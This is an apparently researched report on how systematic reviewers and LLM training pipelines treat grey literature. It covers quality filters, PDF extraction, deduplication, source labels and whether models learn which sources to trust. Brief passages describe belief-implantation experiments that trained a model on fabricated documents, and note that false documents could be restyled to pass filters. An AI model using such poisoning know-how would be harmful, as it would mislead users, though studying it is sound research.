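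McAuley and colleagues describe a similar case involving quinine for leg cramps at night. A team combined four published studies, then found three FDA documents it had missed and repeated the analysis. The published trials had consistently shown a larger benefit than the FDA data.

The Cochrane review that lost all its studies in Hartling and colleagues' analysis was about neuraminidase inhibitors, a class of influenza drugs that includes oseltamivir (Tamiflu). An earlier version had relied on the manufacturer's pooled analysis of trials it had sponsored. After critics questioned this, the reviewers asked the manufacturer for its unpublished data and based the new version entirely on company reports and regulatory documents. The main analysis covered five trials with 3,713 participants and found that symptoms eased about 21 hours sooner with oseltamivir. Without grey literature, the reviewers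 would have had either no estimate or one based on articles they no longer trusted.

The manufacturer had the same financial interest in these documents as in the journal articles, but the documents are more complete. A clinical study report, the long account of a trial that a company prepares for regulators, can include methods and results that a short article leaves out. Corvane's white paper is also a company document, but Corvane chose what to put in it. A single reliability prior for "company report" would treat the white paper and a clinical study report alike.

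The guide *Searching for studies* mentions an example from outside drug research. In a review of multisystemic therapy, a treatment for young people with serious behaviour problems, the largest and most rigorous experiment had not appeared in any peer-reviewed journal or book.

Hartling and colleagues suggest looking for unpublished data when there are few relevant studies or when manufacturers were heavily involved in the published ones, but Schmucker and colleagues doubt that a reviewer can predict whether such data will change the result.

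### What Cochrane asks for and what reviewers do

Cochrane's search standards, on the web page *Searching for studies*, make it mandatory to search trial registers and repositories of results where they are relevant (standard C27). They rate searching for reports, dissertations, theses and conference abstracts as "highly desirable" (standard C28). Cochrane gives the same reason for both, which is that an extensive search reduces the risk of publication bias and finds more of the relevant evidence.

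One argument for giving registers priority is that researchers are supposed to register a trial before they know its result, so reviewers can learn that a study exists even if nobody ever writes it up. Schmucker and colleagues add that searching registers and regulators' websites takes less effort than tracking down theses or conference papers, and they recommend it as a minimum when resources are short. Under another Cochrane standard, C35, reviewers should generally not restrict a search by publication format, because any information about an eligible study may be useful. An assistant that kept only journal articles would not meet this standard.

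Few reviews include grey literature. Van Driel, De Sutter and colleagues screened 2,462 Cochrane reviews for *Searching for unpublished trials in Cochrane reviews may not be worth the effort* and found unpublished trials in 292, about 12%. *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* compares samples of reviews from 2014. Grey literature appeared in 30% of the British assessments, 18% of Cochrane reviews and 9% of others. The British assessments inform decisions about which treatments the health service should fund. Companies often supply unpublished data for them, which may partly explain the higher figure.

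The survey of 155 review authors mentioned earlier gives some reasons. Of the 20 Cochrane authors who replied, 80% had searched for grey literature, compared with about half of the 135 others. Two thirds of the non-Cochrane searchers had looked for it in PubMed, which mostly indexes journal articles. Two thirds of non-Cochrane authors also worried about the quality of grey studies or the amount of detail in them.

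Journal editors may also discourage these searches. Half of the editors who answered the survey would not accept a review that contained items without peer review, and 43% would not accept one with unpublished items. A reviewer who follows C28 could therefore find it harder to publish the result. However, only 46 of the 661 editors contacted took part, and the response rate among authors was also low, so neither group may be typical. The researchers suspect that authors who ignored the survey were less likely to have searched for grey literature, in which case authors search for it less often than the survey found.

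Faster reviews often cut the search for grey literature. Ganann, Ciliska and Thomas (2010), in *Expediting systematic reviews*, examined reviews completed in three weeks to six months and found that several had limited their searches for unpublished work. They cite a comparison in which rapid and full reviews of the same topics reached broadly similar conclusions, though the full reviews gave more detail. An AI research assistant can search a register in seconds, so it has less reason to skip one.

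### Are grey studies less reliable?

According to the survey, no known study had compared grey and other research on internal validity, which is how well a study's methods protect its result from bias. At least two earlier studies had done so, including the report by Egger and colleagues, which the survey cites.

Egger and colleagues compared the journal and grey trials in their sample using quality ratings that Cochrane reviewers had already given them. Patients or the people assessing them did not know who had received which treatment in 66% of journal trials and 45% of grey ones. Allocation was adequately concealed in 41% of journal trials and 34% of grey ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the gap may come from thin reporting, because a trial that did not describe its precautions was counted as lacking them, and 45% of the grey trials appeared as abstracts, which have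 little room for methods.

McLeod and Weisz (2004), in *Using Dissertations to Examine Potential Bias in Child and Adolescent Clinical Trials*, found almost the opposite for psychotherapy. They compared 121 studies from dissertations with 134 published ones, all with random assignment, and scored their methods out of nine on features such as low dropout and assessors who did not know which treatment participants received. The dissertations had smaller samples but scored slightly higher overall, 3.55 against 3.21. Their average effect was less than half that of the published studies, and a difference remained after adjusting for methods. Weak methods are therefore unlikely to explain the smaller effects, and publication bias is more plausible. The dissertations also reported an average of 11 outcome measures, against about six in the published studies. This could reflect selective reporting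 in journals, where authors drop outcomes that showed no effect, although the published studies may have measured fewer outcomes to begin with.

These results concern different kinds of grey literature. A dissertation has examiners and plenty of space, while a conference abstract may give interim results in 300 words. We can't infer much from either comparison about white papers or think-tank reports, whose authors often don't run trials.

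Including grey studies can create bias instead of removing it when those studies are weak. Egger and colleagues found that trials with inadequate or unclear concealment showed benefits 21% larger than well-concealed trials, while the difference between journal and grey trials was 7%. In one of Hartling and colleagues' reviews, on placing maltreated children with relatives, five of the ten studies were dissertations, and including them made the estimated benefit larger. Schmucker and colleagues note that manufacturers' own studies of drugs and devices tend to reach more favourable conclusions, and that the data companies release can be incomplete or disagree with the trial's register entry. They advise running the analysis with and without the grey studies to see whether the answer changes.

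When Egger and colleagues removed the 153 unpublished trials from their sample, 4 of 60 meta-analyses gained or lost statistical significance. Removing trials with poor or unclear allocation concealment had that effect in 16 of 39. The comparison is not quite fair, because the trials removed made up 61% of the second sample, and losing that much data makes any estimate less precise. Egger and colleagues still recommend that reviewers with limited resources prioritize appraising trials thoroughly over searching more extensively.

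## How do the filters that build training data treat grey literature?

Developers filter web pages with small classifiers that score a page almost instantly from its wording, because there are too many pages for people to check. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that 9.7 billion web documents remained after duplicates were removed. People who tested INSPECT-SR, the tool for spotting untrustworthy trials, needed a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that pace, one person working day and night would need about 830,000 years to check all the Olmo 3 documents. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that one common type of classifier can score 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a single server without graphics chips.

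### How developers build a quality filter

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Developers choose a small reference set of texts they consider good. They train a classifier to tell documents in this set from documents in a raw web crawl, using equal numbers of each. The classifier then gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to belong to the reference set. Developers keep the pages with the highest scores. In *DataComp-LM*, a large comparison of filtering methods, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents and kept the top 10% of pages.

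Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be how common documents like $x$ are in the reference set, and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ how common they are in the crawl. A perfect classifier would give the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

If news articles make up 10% of both collections, they score 0.5. If evaluation reports make up 0.2% of the reference set and 0.05% of the crawl, they score 0.8, so they rank above news although the reference set contains far fewer of them. A page can therefore score well without closely resembling the typical reference text, as long as it resembles the typical web page even less. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering usually improved a model's test results but often made it worse at predicting the reference texts. They conclude that these filters work mainly by removing noise.

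This could help a well-written report, but the formula doesn't measure accuracy. If Corvane corrected the 40% in its white paper to 10%, the score would hardly change.

Developers don't usually mean "reliable" when they call data "high quality". Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes a widely used web corpus, says that the term is not well defined and that people can't always recognise quality by reading a document. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing pages. Developers judge a filter by training a model on the pages it keeps and giving the model standard tests. A filter can pass this check and still keep many false claims if the tests don't cover them.

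### From encyclopaedias to chatbot conversations

The choice of reference texts has changed a good deal since GPT-3. The last column below is a rough judgement.

| Filter | What counts as good | Would the examples include grey literature? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts | Some, if Reddit users linked to it |
| LLaMA (2023) | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Probably, since Wikipedia cites official reports |
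| DataComp-LM (2024) | Instructions with model answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | Very little |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Pages that a language model rates as educational | Some, if it reads like teaching material |
| UltraFineWeb (2025) | Instruction data, textbook-style text, highly rated web pages | Some |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | The two DataComp-LM sources plus two sets of chatbot conversations | Very little |

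Li and colleagues compared several reference sets while keeping everything else the same. A model trained on pages chosen with their own reference set averaged 41.0 over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on pages chosen with a GPT-3-style set and with Wikipedia alone averaged 37.5 and 35.7. These results help explain why other developers copied the recipe. But pages that resemble answers to questions may be good practice for question-answering tests, and a city's evaluation of its school meals contains few such answers.

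To build the FineWeb-Edu filter, developers have a large language model score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then train a small model to imitate those scores. They usually keep pages that score at least 3. A report that is relevant to policy scores well only if it also seems useful for teaching.

All this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that very little is known about the training data of some models, even ones with downloadable weights such as Llama 3. Commercial research assistants may rely on models whose developers filtered their data quite differently.

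### Who loses out

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. For example, an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees went with a one-point rise in the average score. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained about 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

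They also scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. With samples this large, a gap of more than about two percentage points between the shares of articles passing any cut-off would have been significant, so the filter was nearly useless for telling the groups apart. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish accurate stories, but this is still the most direct evidence that such a filter does not measure accuracy.

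Style and subject mattered more. Among student opinion pieces, doubling the length raised the score by about nine percentage points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five. A long, impersonal government report would have an advantage on both counts, and a similar white paper might too.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to work out who ran it. Six were quality filters and four checked whether a page was in English. One set of rules, which removes pages for faults such as repetition or too many symbols, discarded 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages did worse than individuals' under nearly every filter, even on the same topic. The one exception was the filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, the reference set most likely to contain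 official reports.

The 28.3% is not a loss rate for grey literature, because most of these organisations seem to be businesses, and a random page from an agency's site is more likely to be a contact page or a news item than a report. The results by topic are more encouraging. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages that most resembled Wikipedia, 26% of pages from sites about research and universities survived. But the language filters could be a problem for bilingual government sites. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language.

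A newer audit, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), tested how much presentation alone can change a score. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from failing to passing. (The abstract says about 7%, which is closer to the result for another classifier.) Scores rose on average in all 26 subject areas. The model may have changed some content, so the figures are approximate. Even so, an organisation that can afford a good editor has an advantage over one that posts its analyst's unedited draft, and somebody planting false documents could raise their scores the same way.

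Part of the error seems to come from the large model that supplied the original scores. On 100 pages, human raters using the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

### What models learn from filtered text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models on different versions of two corpora and compared their answers to questions from several fields. Removing the 9% of web pages with the lowest quality scores improved results by 2.5% on average. The gain fell to 0.7% when they removed just over half the pages.

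Academic and biomedical papers in the Pile, a mixed corpus, got some of the lowest quality scores of any source. Yet removing low-scoring text from C4, a corpus of web pages, improved answers to academic and biomedical questions the most, by about 6%. The difference in corpora likely explains this apparent contradiction, so the result doesn't show that a model answers scientific questions better without scientific papers.

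Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile. Removing the general web crawl lowered average results by 4.8%, and removing biomedical papers made answers to biomedical questions 5.8% worse. Removing the other academic papers did not worsen answers to academic questions, perhaps because the same facts also appeared on web pages and in books. Facts in grey literature may not be duplicated in this way; the results of a city's school meals programme, for example, may appear in only one report. Standard tests are unlikely to cover those results, so a developer could delete the report and see no drop in any score.

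Longpre and colleagues generally advised including as many sources as possible. Li and colleagues later found that whether this helps depends on how good the web filter is. They replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific preprints, code and a question-and-answer site. This raised the score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when it came from their own stricter filter. They didn't add a collection of reports, so we can't tell from this experiment whether grey literature would help or hurt.

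### Reports as PDFs

Many reports exist only as PDFs, which most web corpora left out until recently. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) explains that PDFs make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open corpora, and are expensive to process. Common Crawl also cut off every file at one megabyte until 2025, when it raised the limit to five. In a crawl from early 2023, 25.6% of PDFs were incomplete, compared with about 2% of ordinary web pages.

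Hugging Face went back to the original addresses of 303 million PDFs that seemed incomplete and recovered 137 million usable files, or 45%. Dead links were more common in older crawls, so old reports were less likely to be included. The resulting corpus has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents, according to the PDF Association, an industry body. The association also complains that the developers overlooked the metadata and structural tags inside PDFs. Metadata could sometimes supply the author and date when extraction loses the cover page.

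Tables are a particular problem. When Hugging Face tested different ways of handling them, models did best when every table was deleted from the training data. The developers did not trust this result because only two of their tests involved reading tables, so they cleaned up the broken tables instead. The Olmo 3 developers discarded any PDF that was more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, a rule that could easily exclude a statistical office's most informative reports. This step and a second check for English reduced their collection from 148 million documents to 108 million.

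Extraction can also add text that was never in the document. Hugging Face used a model to transcribe scanned pages, and it invented fluent paragraphs for some pages that were blank or contained only graphics. The developers estimated that this affected about 0.1% of pages and used a second model to find and remove them.

Hugging Face then tried several scoring schemes. One, based on the DataComp-LM idea of quality, would give minutes and administrative documents 2 points out of 5, research papers 3 and how-to guides 4. A cut-off of 3.5 would normally exclude a careful evaluation of school meals but could keep a recipe. The developers used this scheme only to filter spam out of the main English corpus, which removed about 14% of the documents. For a smaller corpus, they kept the top 10% in each language by a different score, which is higher for material suitable for schoolchildren and lower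 for concepts that are too advanced. According to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu*, this smaller corpus has more than 350 billion tokens in 69 languages.

A third scheme gave its top marks to advanced research and expert analysis. Filtering with it barely improved test results, and higher cut-offs made them worse. Hugging Face suggests this may be because none of its tests required expert knowledge.

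These scores also depend on only a small part of a long report. The FineWeb-Edu classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, or about a page of text, which in a government report might be the title page and table of contents. For PDFs, Hugging Face scored the first 2,048 tokens, also scored the last 2,048 in longer documents, and used the higher score. In a 90-page report with about 60,000 tokens, those two samples cover 7% of the text, so a high-scoring foreword could be enough to get the whole report included.

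### Collections that start from the publisher

Some developers avoid part of this problem by collecting documents directly from institutions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes more than 2.7 million documents from the US Government Publishing Office, such as budget reports and transcripts of congressional hearings. The finance collection in *Common Corpus* (2025) has over 23 billion tokens and more than 1.36 million original PDFs, from the World Trade Organization and the AMF, France's financial markets regulator. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) draws on Dutch and Belgian council papers, parliamentary documents and agency publications.

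The licence then acts as a filter unrelated to quality. Many governments release their documents into the public domain or under open licences, while companies and think tanks usually keep their copyright. A training set limited to open text might therefore contain many more evaluations by governments of their own programmes than criticisms from outside.

Selection also depends on a source's size. The Olmo 3 developers considered a source for the main stage of training only if it had enough tokens to affect the model, and they saved small but valuable sources for a later stage. Even the whole finance collection would make up only 0.4% of their 6-trillion-token training mix. Longpre and colleagues found that removing legal documents, 9% of their corpus, lowered average results by 0.6%, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of official text.

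### Copies, templates and weights

Web crawls contain many duplicates. The Olmo 3 developers began deduplication with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. They then deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words), keeping at least one copy of each.

To find near-copies, developers usually break each document into short overlapping sequences of words. The similarity of two documents, $J$, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing billions of documents in pairs would take too long, so a method called MinHash gives each document a set of short codes, constructed so that any one code matches with probability $J$. If the codes come in $b$ groups of $r$, and two documents count as near-copies when every code in at least one group matches, the chance of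 this is

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^r)^b$$

Hugging Face used 14 groups of eight hashes for its web corpora. With these settings, two documents with a similarity of 0.5 have a 5% chance of matching. The chance rises to 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and to nearly 100% at 0.9.

Removing near-copies works well for a press release that 200 news sites have copied. The release appears about once in the training data, so the repetition doesn't look like 200 confirmations, although versions that journalists have thoroughly reworded would survive. But the copy that is kept may not be the original. The Olmo 3 developers kept the page that the crawler had visited most recently from each group of near-copies, and that page could just as well come from a news site as from the agency that issued the release.

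Templates are harder to handle. An agency's annual reports may share most of their text and differ mainly in the figures, so near-duplicate removal could delete all but one year's report. If twenty reports carry the same paragraph on the limits of their data, removing repeated passages may leave it in only one of them. Official documents often contain standard wording, and *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (Skianis, 2025) examines such patterns in decisions from Greece's public transparency website. Near-duplicate removal took out only 2.3% of the PDFs collected for Olmo 3, so the problem may be smaller there than on the web.

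To set the mixture weights for Olmo 3, the developers trained many very small models on different mixtures, used the test results to predict which mixture would work best, and limited how often any group could repeat. The last column below gives the average number of appearances per document, calculated as in the earlier example:

| Group | Tokens available | Tokens in training mix | Average appearances |
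|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| PDFs, mainly from academic sites | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |

On average, the school meals report would count 1.5 times as much in the PDF collection as on a web page, and an arXiv preprint would count nearly three times as much as the PDF of the report. These weights reflect performance on tests, especially in science, mathematics and programming, not the reliability of preprints.

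Web pages also vary widely around these averages. Within each topic, the developers dropped pages with low quality scores and repeated those with high ones. In one of their examples, they dropped the bottom 40% of pages and included the top 5% seven times each. Because the score also determines how often a page appears in the training data, one report could appear seven times as often as an equally accurate one because its prose is smoother.

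### How to measure what survives

None of these audits or corpus descriptions gives a survival rate for grey literature. To measure one, researchers could draw a sample from library catalogues, thesis repositories and lists of government publications, with journal articles for comparison. Sampling from the crawl itself would miss every report that the crawler never found. They would then follow each document through the stages. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the shares that pass crawling, text extraction, quality filtering and deduplication, each out of the documents that reached that stage, and $m$ is how often a surviving document appears in training, the average number of appearances is

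$$A = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4 \, m$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.95 and 1.5 multiplied together, the average report would appear 0.17 times in the training data. With separate figures for each stage, developers could tell whether the main problem is missing PDFs, strict scores or something else. A sample of a thousand documents of each type would be enough to estimate an overall survival rate of around 10% to within two percentage points.

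It would also be useful to know whether filters are more likely to keep the better reports. Reviewers could rate the risk of bias in a few hundred reports without seeing the filter's scores, and researchers could then compare how often the filter keeps reports with low and high risk. Much of this is already possible with Olmo 3, whose developers have released their training mix, quality classifier and deduplication software. For most commercial models, only the developer could run the test.

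## Can a model learn during training which sources to trust?

Developers can keep doubtful documents instead of deleting them, and use metadata conditioning, which puts a web address or another label in front of each text to show where it came from. The model can then learn different things from a ministry's website and a company's, so a developer could keep both the school meals report and Corvane's white paper without treating them alike. There is fairly good evidence that labels make training more efficient, although researchers disagree about which ones work. There is much less evidence that they lead a model to trust the right sources.

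Many models get no source labels during training. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, points out that a model trained on plain text can tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

### Training with the web address attached

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, introduced a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the domain name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. If $m$ is this label and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the document's tokens, training minimises

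$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid m, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The label can help the model predict the text, but the model isn't scored on predicting the label. Developers leave the labels out for the last 10% of training so that the model also learns to work without them, because users rarely put a web address in front of their questions.

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of data without labels. An unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The final phase of training, which omits the labels, was essential, because a model that had labels throughout training scored only 50.3% when tested without them.

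The method takes almost no extra work, because the crawler already records the address of every page. The address is useful for PDF reports because it remains available even when text extraction loses the cover page. But it may not be the publisher's address, because deduplication can keep a reposted copy of an agency's report instead of the original.

Labels are also used in training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes placing the content type, language, subject area and source before each training text. Its examples of content types are code, book, paper and web. With categories this broad, a doctoral thesis and a sales brochure could both count as "web".

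### Which labels work?

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that labelling training text with web addresses sped up training, but other labels did not. With full addresses, their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed only 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. However, this gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Neither labels based on the FineWeb-Edu score for educational value nor labels for 576 combinations of topic and format sped up training. Gao and colleagues, however, had found topic labels about as useful as addresses.

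Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, explain this by how finely the labels divide the documents. The quality labels in the earlier experiment had only three values, the whole-number scores 3, 4 and 5 that pass the FineWeb-Edu cut-off. When the researchers used two-digit scores, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard model. It needed 80 billion with topic and format labels that a language model had written freely for each page. The topic labels in the MeCo experiments were also written freely, and included phrases such as "technology leader biography".

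The table gives the gain in average test score, in percentage points, over a model trained without labels. The two columns use different data and tests, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Label before each document | Gao and colleagues | *Beyond URLs* |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Domain name only | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Domain name replaced by a random string | +1.0 | Not tested |
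| Freely written topic (with format in *Beyond URLs*) | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| One of 576 topic and format combinations | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Two-digit quality score | Not tested | +0.6 |
| Quality score with three values | Not tested | −0.1 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every document | Not tested | +0.4 |

How fine the labels are could plausibly explain the disagreement about topics, but it doesn't explain why Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi got no gain over standard training when they tried the MeCo recipe itself. They suggest that their different data, model or tests could be responsible. The differences in results are also small, and Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. *Beyond URLs* gives averages of three runs for the labels that beat standard training, but its figures for the standard model and the coarse labels seem to come from single runs.

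Meaningless tokens carry no information about a document, yet adding them produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for detailed quality scores. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, so the model may use them to track quality it has inferred from the text. In that case, part of the benefit of labels doesn't depend on information about the source.

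For grey literature, these results suggest that a label such as "government report" or "white paper" may be too broad to speed up training, and that the issuing body's web address would work better. Gao and colleagues also found that labelling only the most common sites, and marking the rest as unknown, worked less well than labelling them all. A small council's site or a university's thesis archive is likely to be among the rarer ones, so a developer who labelled only the common sites would leave much of the grey literature unlabelled.

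### Faster learning and better judgement

A model can learn faster from text labelled by source without learning which sources are accurate. Random strings worked as well as real domain names when used as labels, so the model only needed to identify which documents came from the same site, not recognise the site's name. Gao and colleagues consider it possible that the model then learned from the documents' content that some sites were more useful than others. They also suggest that the labels may simply help the model organise its training text, without it learning anything about quality.

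Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA is the most relevant to trust. It asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The MeCo model scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for the standard model. But two models trained without labels, one on more data and the other on more strictly filtered data, both scored 37.8%, so labels may have no special effect on truthfulness.

Users can also steer a model trained this way by putting a web address before their question. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model probably produces the kind of text that would go with the address, rather than relying on what it learned about the site's reliability. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved results on a test of common knowledge, although no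 such site could have earned a reputation during training.

Labels are most clearly useful when several answers are valid in different circumstances. In *MAPLE* (2026), models trained on news text with information about its place of origin did modestly but consistently better on questions whose answers vary by location. Most of the benefit seemed to come from the web address. The paper suggests adding publication dates, so that a model could give different answers to "Who is the president?" for different years. Corvane's 40% and the 10% from a fair comparison, however, are rival estimates of the same effect. With labels, a model could learn that vendors tend to report large effects and independent evaluators small ones, but it would still need some reason to prefer the evaluators when a user asks a question without a label.

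### An experiment with random tags

In *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can acquire such a preference. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with an alias, a random string of characters. They then further trained an existing 2.8-billion-parameter language model in two stages.

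In the first stage, the model was trained on questions and answers about the aliases, such as when "xyz" was born, and on definitions stating which person each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. One tag always marked true definitions, and the other always marked false ones. The definitions and the questions were separate training examples, so the model could learn which tag marked true definitions only by connecting information across examples.

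In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions, all for new aliases. All the definitions were true, but half carried the tag that had previously marked false ones. When asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag. In the version published in 2024, the researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from definitions with each tag without being trained to do so.

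The effect was small but statistically significant. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show it only in graphs and don't give a figure for the gap. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. On a harder set of questions about books and films, of the GPT-Neo models they tried, only the largest showed it. The effect also weakened as the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) increased, and it almost disappeared when every step used the whole dataset. Overall performance fell as well, so it's hard to know whether the very large batches used in large-scale training would suppress the effect.

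When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions under a tag it had never seen than with those under the reliable tag, contrary to what the idea of trust would suggest. Perhaps it had learned to discount the unreliable tag but not to give the reliable one extra weight. If real models behave like this, they would believe a company with no track record by default. On these direct questions, the effect vanished if the person's name came before the alias.

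A variation on the first stage shows a danger of trusting sources by reputation. In it, 95% of the definitions tagged reliable were true, and 95% of those tagged unreliable were false. The model absorbed the false definitions tagged reliable more than the true definitions tagged unreliable, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. A model might likewise absorb a respected agency's rare mistake more readily than a vendor's correct figure.

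It isn't clear why this happens, but one possible explanation involves gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model's weights. If learning a definition moves the weights in nearly the same direction as learning the answers to related questions, learning the definition will also improve those answers. After the first stage, the two directions matched better for the reliable tag, even on aliases the model had not yet seen. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a broader interpretation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why the source's statements fit the other training data. It cites a similar demonstration by Berglund and colleagues from 2023.

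All these experiments used toy data. A more realistic test would use websites whose accuracy researchers already knew. They could add invented facts to pages from accurate and inaccurate sites, keeping the writing style and number of repetitions the same. They could then train a model on pages labelled with their web addresses, finish training on unlabelled pages, and ask about the facts without mentioning any site. If the model recalled more facts from the accurate sites, source labels would be helping it learn more from reliable sources, which is what a developer of research assistants wants.

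### Style, agreement and repetition

Models can also favour some texts without any labels. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained a model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For example, newspaper-style biographies gave one set of facts about each person, and novel-style biographies gave another. The model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper version in 63.9% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. The figure was 59.1% for scientific reports over social media posts and 59.5% for correct spelling over poor spelling. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models.

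A white paper written like a scientific report might therefore have an advantage over a practitioner's blog post in training as well as in filtering.

Li, Cao and colleagues think the preference arises because formal texts usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed facts to two groups of invented newspapers. On some topics, most of the other training texts supported one group. The model then favoured that group even on new topics where no other text supported either side. As in the experiment with tags, the model can learn only which source agrees with its other data, and this is a good guide to reliability only if the other data are mostly right.

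A test with a much larger model suggests that the source may matter less than these experiments imply. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents written to support a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Who made the claim had little effect on how firmly the model adopted it. Consistency across documents and direct repetition mattered more. The model kept plausible false claims even after the researchers told it that its training had included something false, though it held claims that contradicted basic science less firmly. The researchers used 40,000 documents per claim, far more than most industry claims would get.

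### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Data compression may explain why consistency matters. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. If a hundred people make a hundred different mistakes in multiplication, a model has to memorise each one, while a single rule covers all the correct answers. But if everybody makes the same mistake, the false rule is about as short as the true one. Training to predict text would therefore filter out the scattered errors but keep the consistent one.

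Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* by training small models on mathematics problems with a mix of correct and incorrect solutions. In the first version of the paper, models shown equal numbers of each preferred the correct solution in 83.1% of comparisons when the errors were random. The preference disappeared when all the errors followed one false rule, such as calculating $a \times b$ as $a \times (b-1)$.

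The revised version shows that much of the 83.1% came from the method of measurement. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are split equally among five wrong answers. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. In a comparison with any single wrong answer, the correct one would always win, although the model had no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

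$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

On this measure, the correct answer's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, compared with the 50% expected if the model simply reproduced the frequencies. When the false answers followed a consistent rule, the share stayed at about 50%. Models up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia articles consistently throughout the text, and the models did not prefer the originals.

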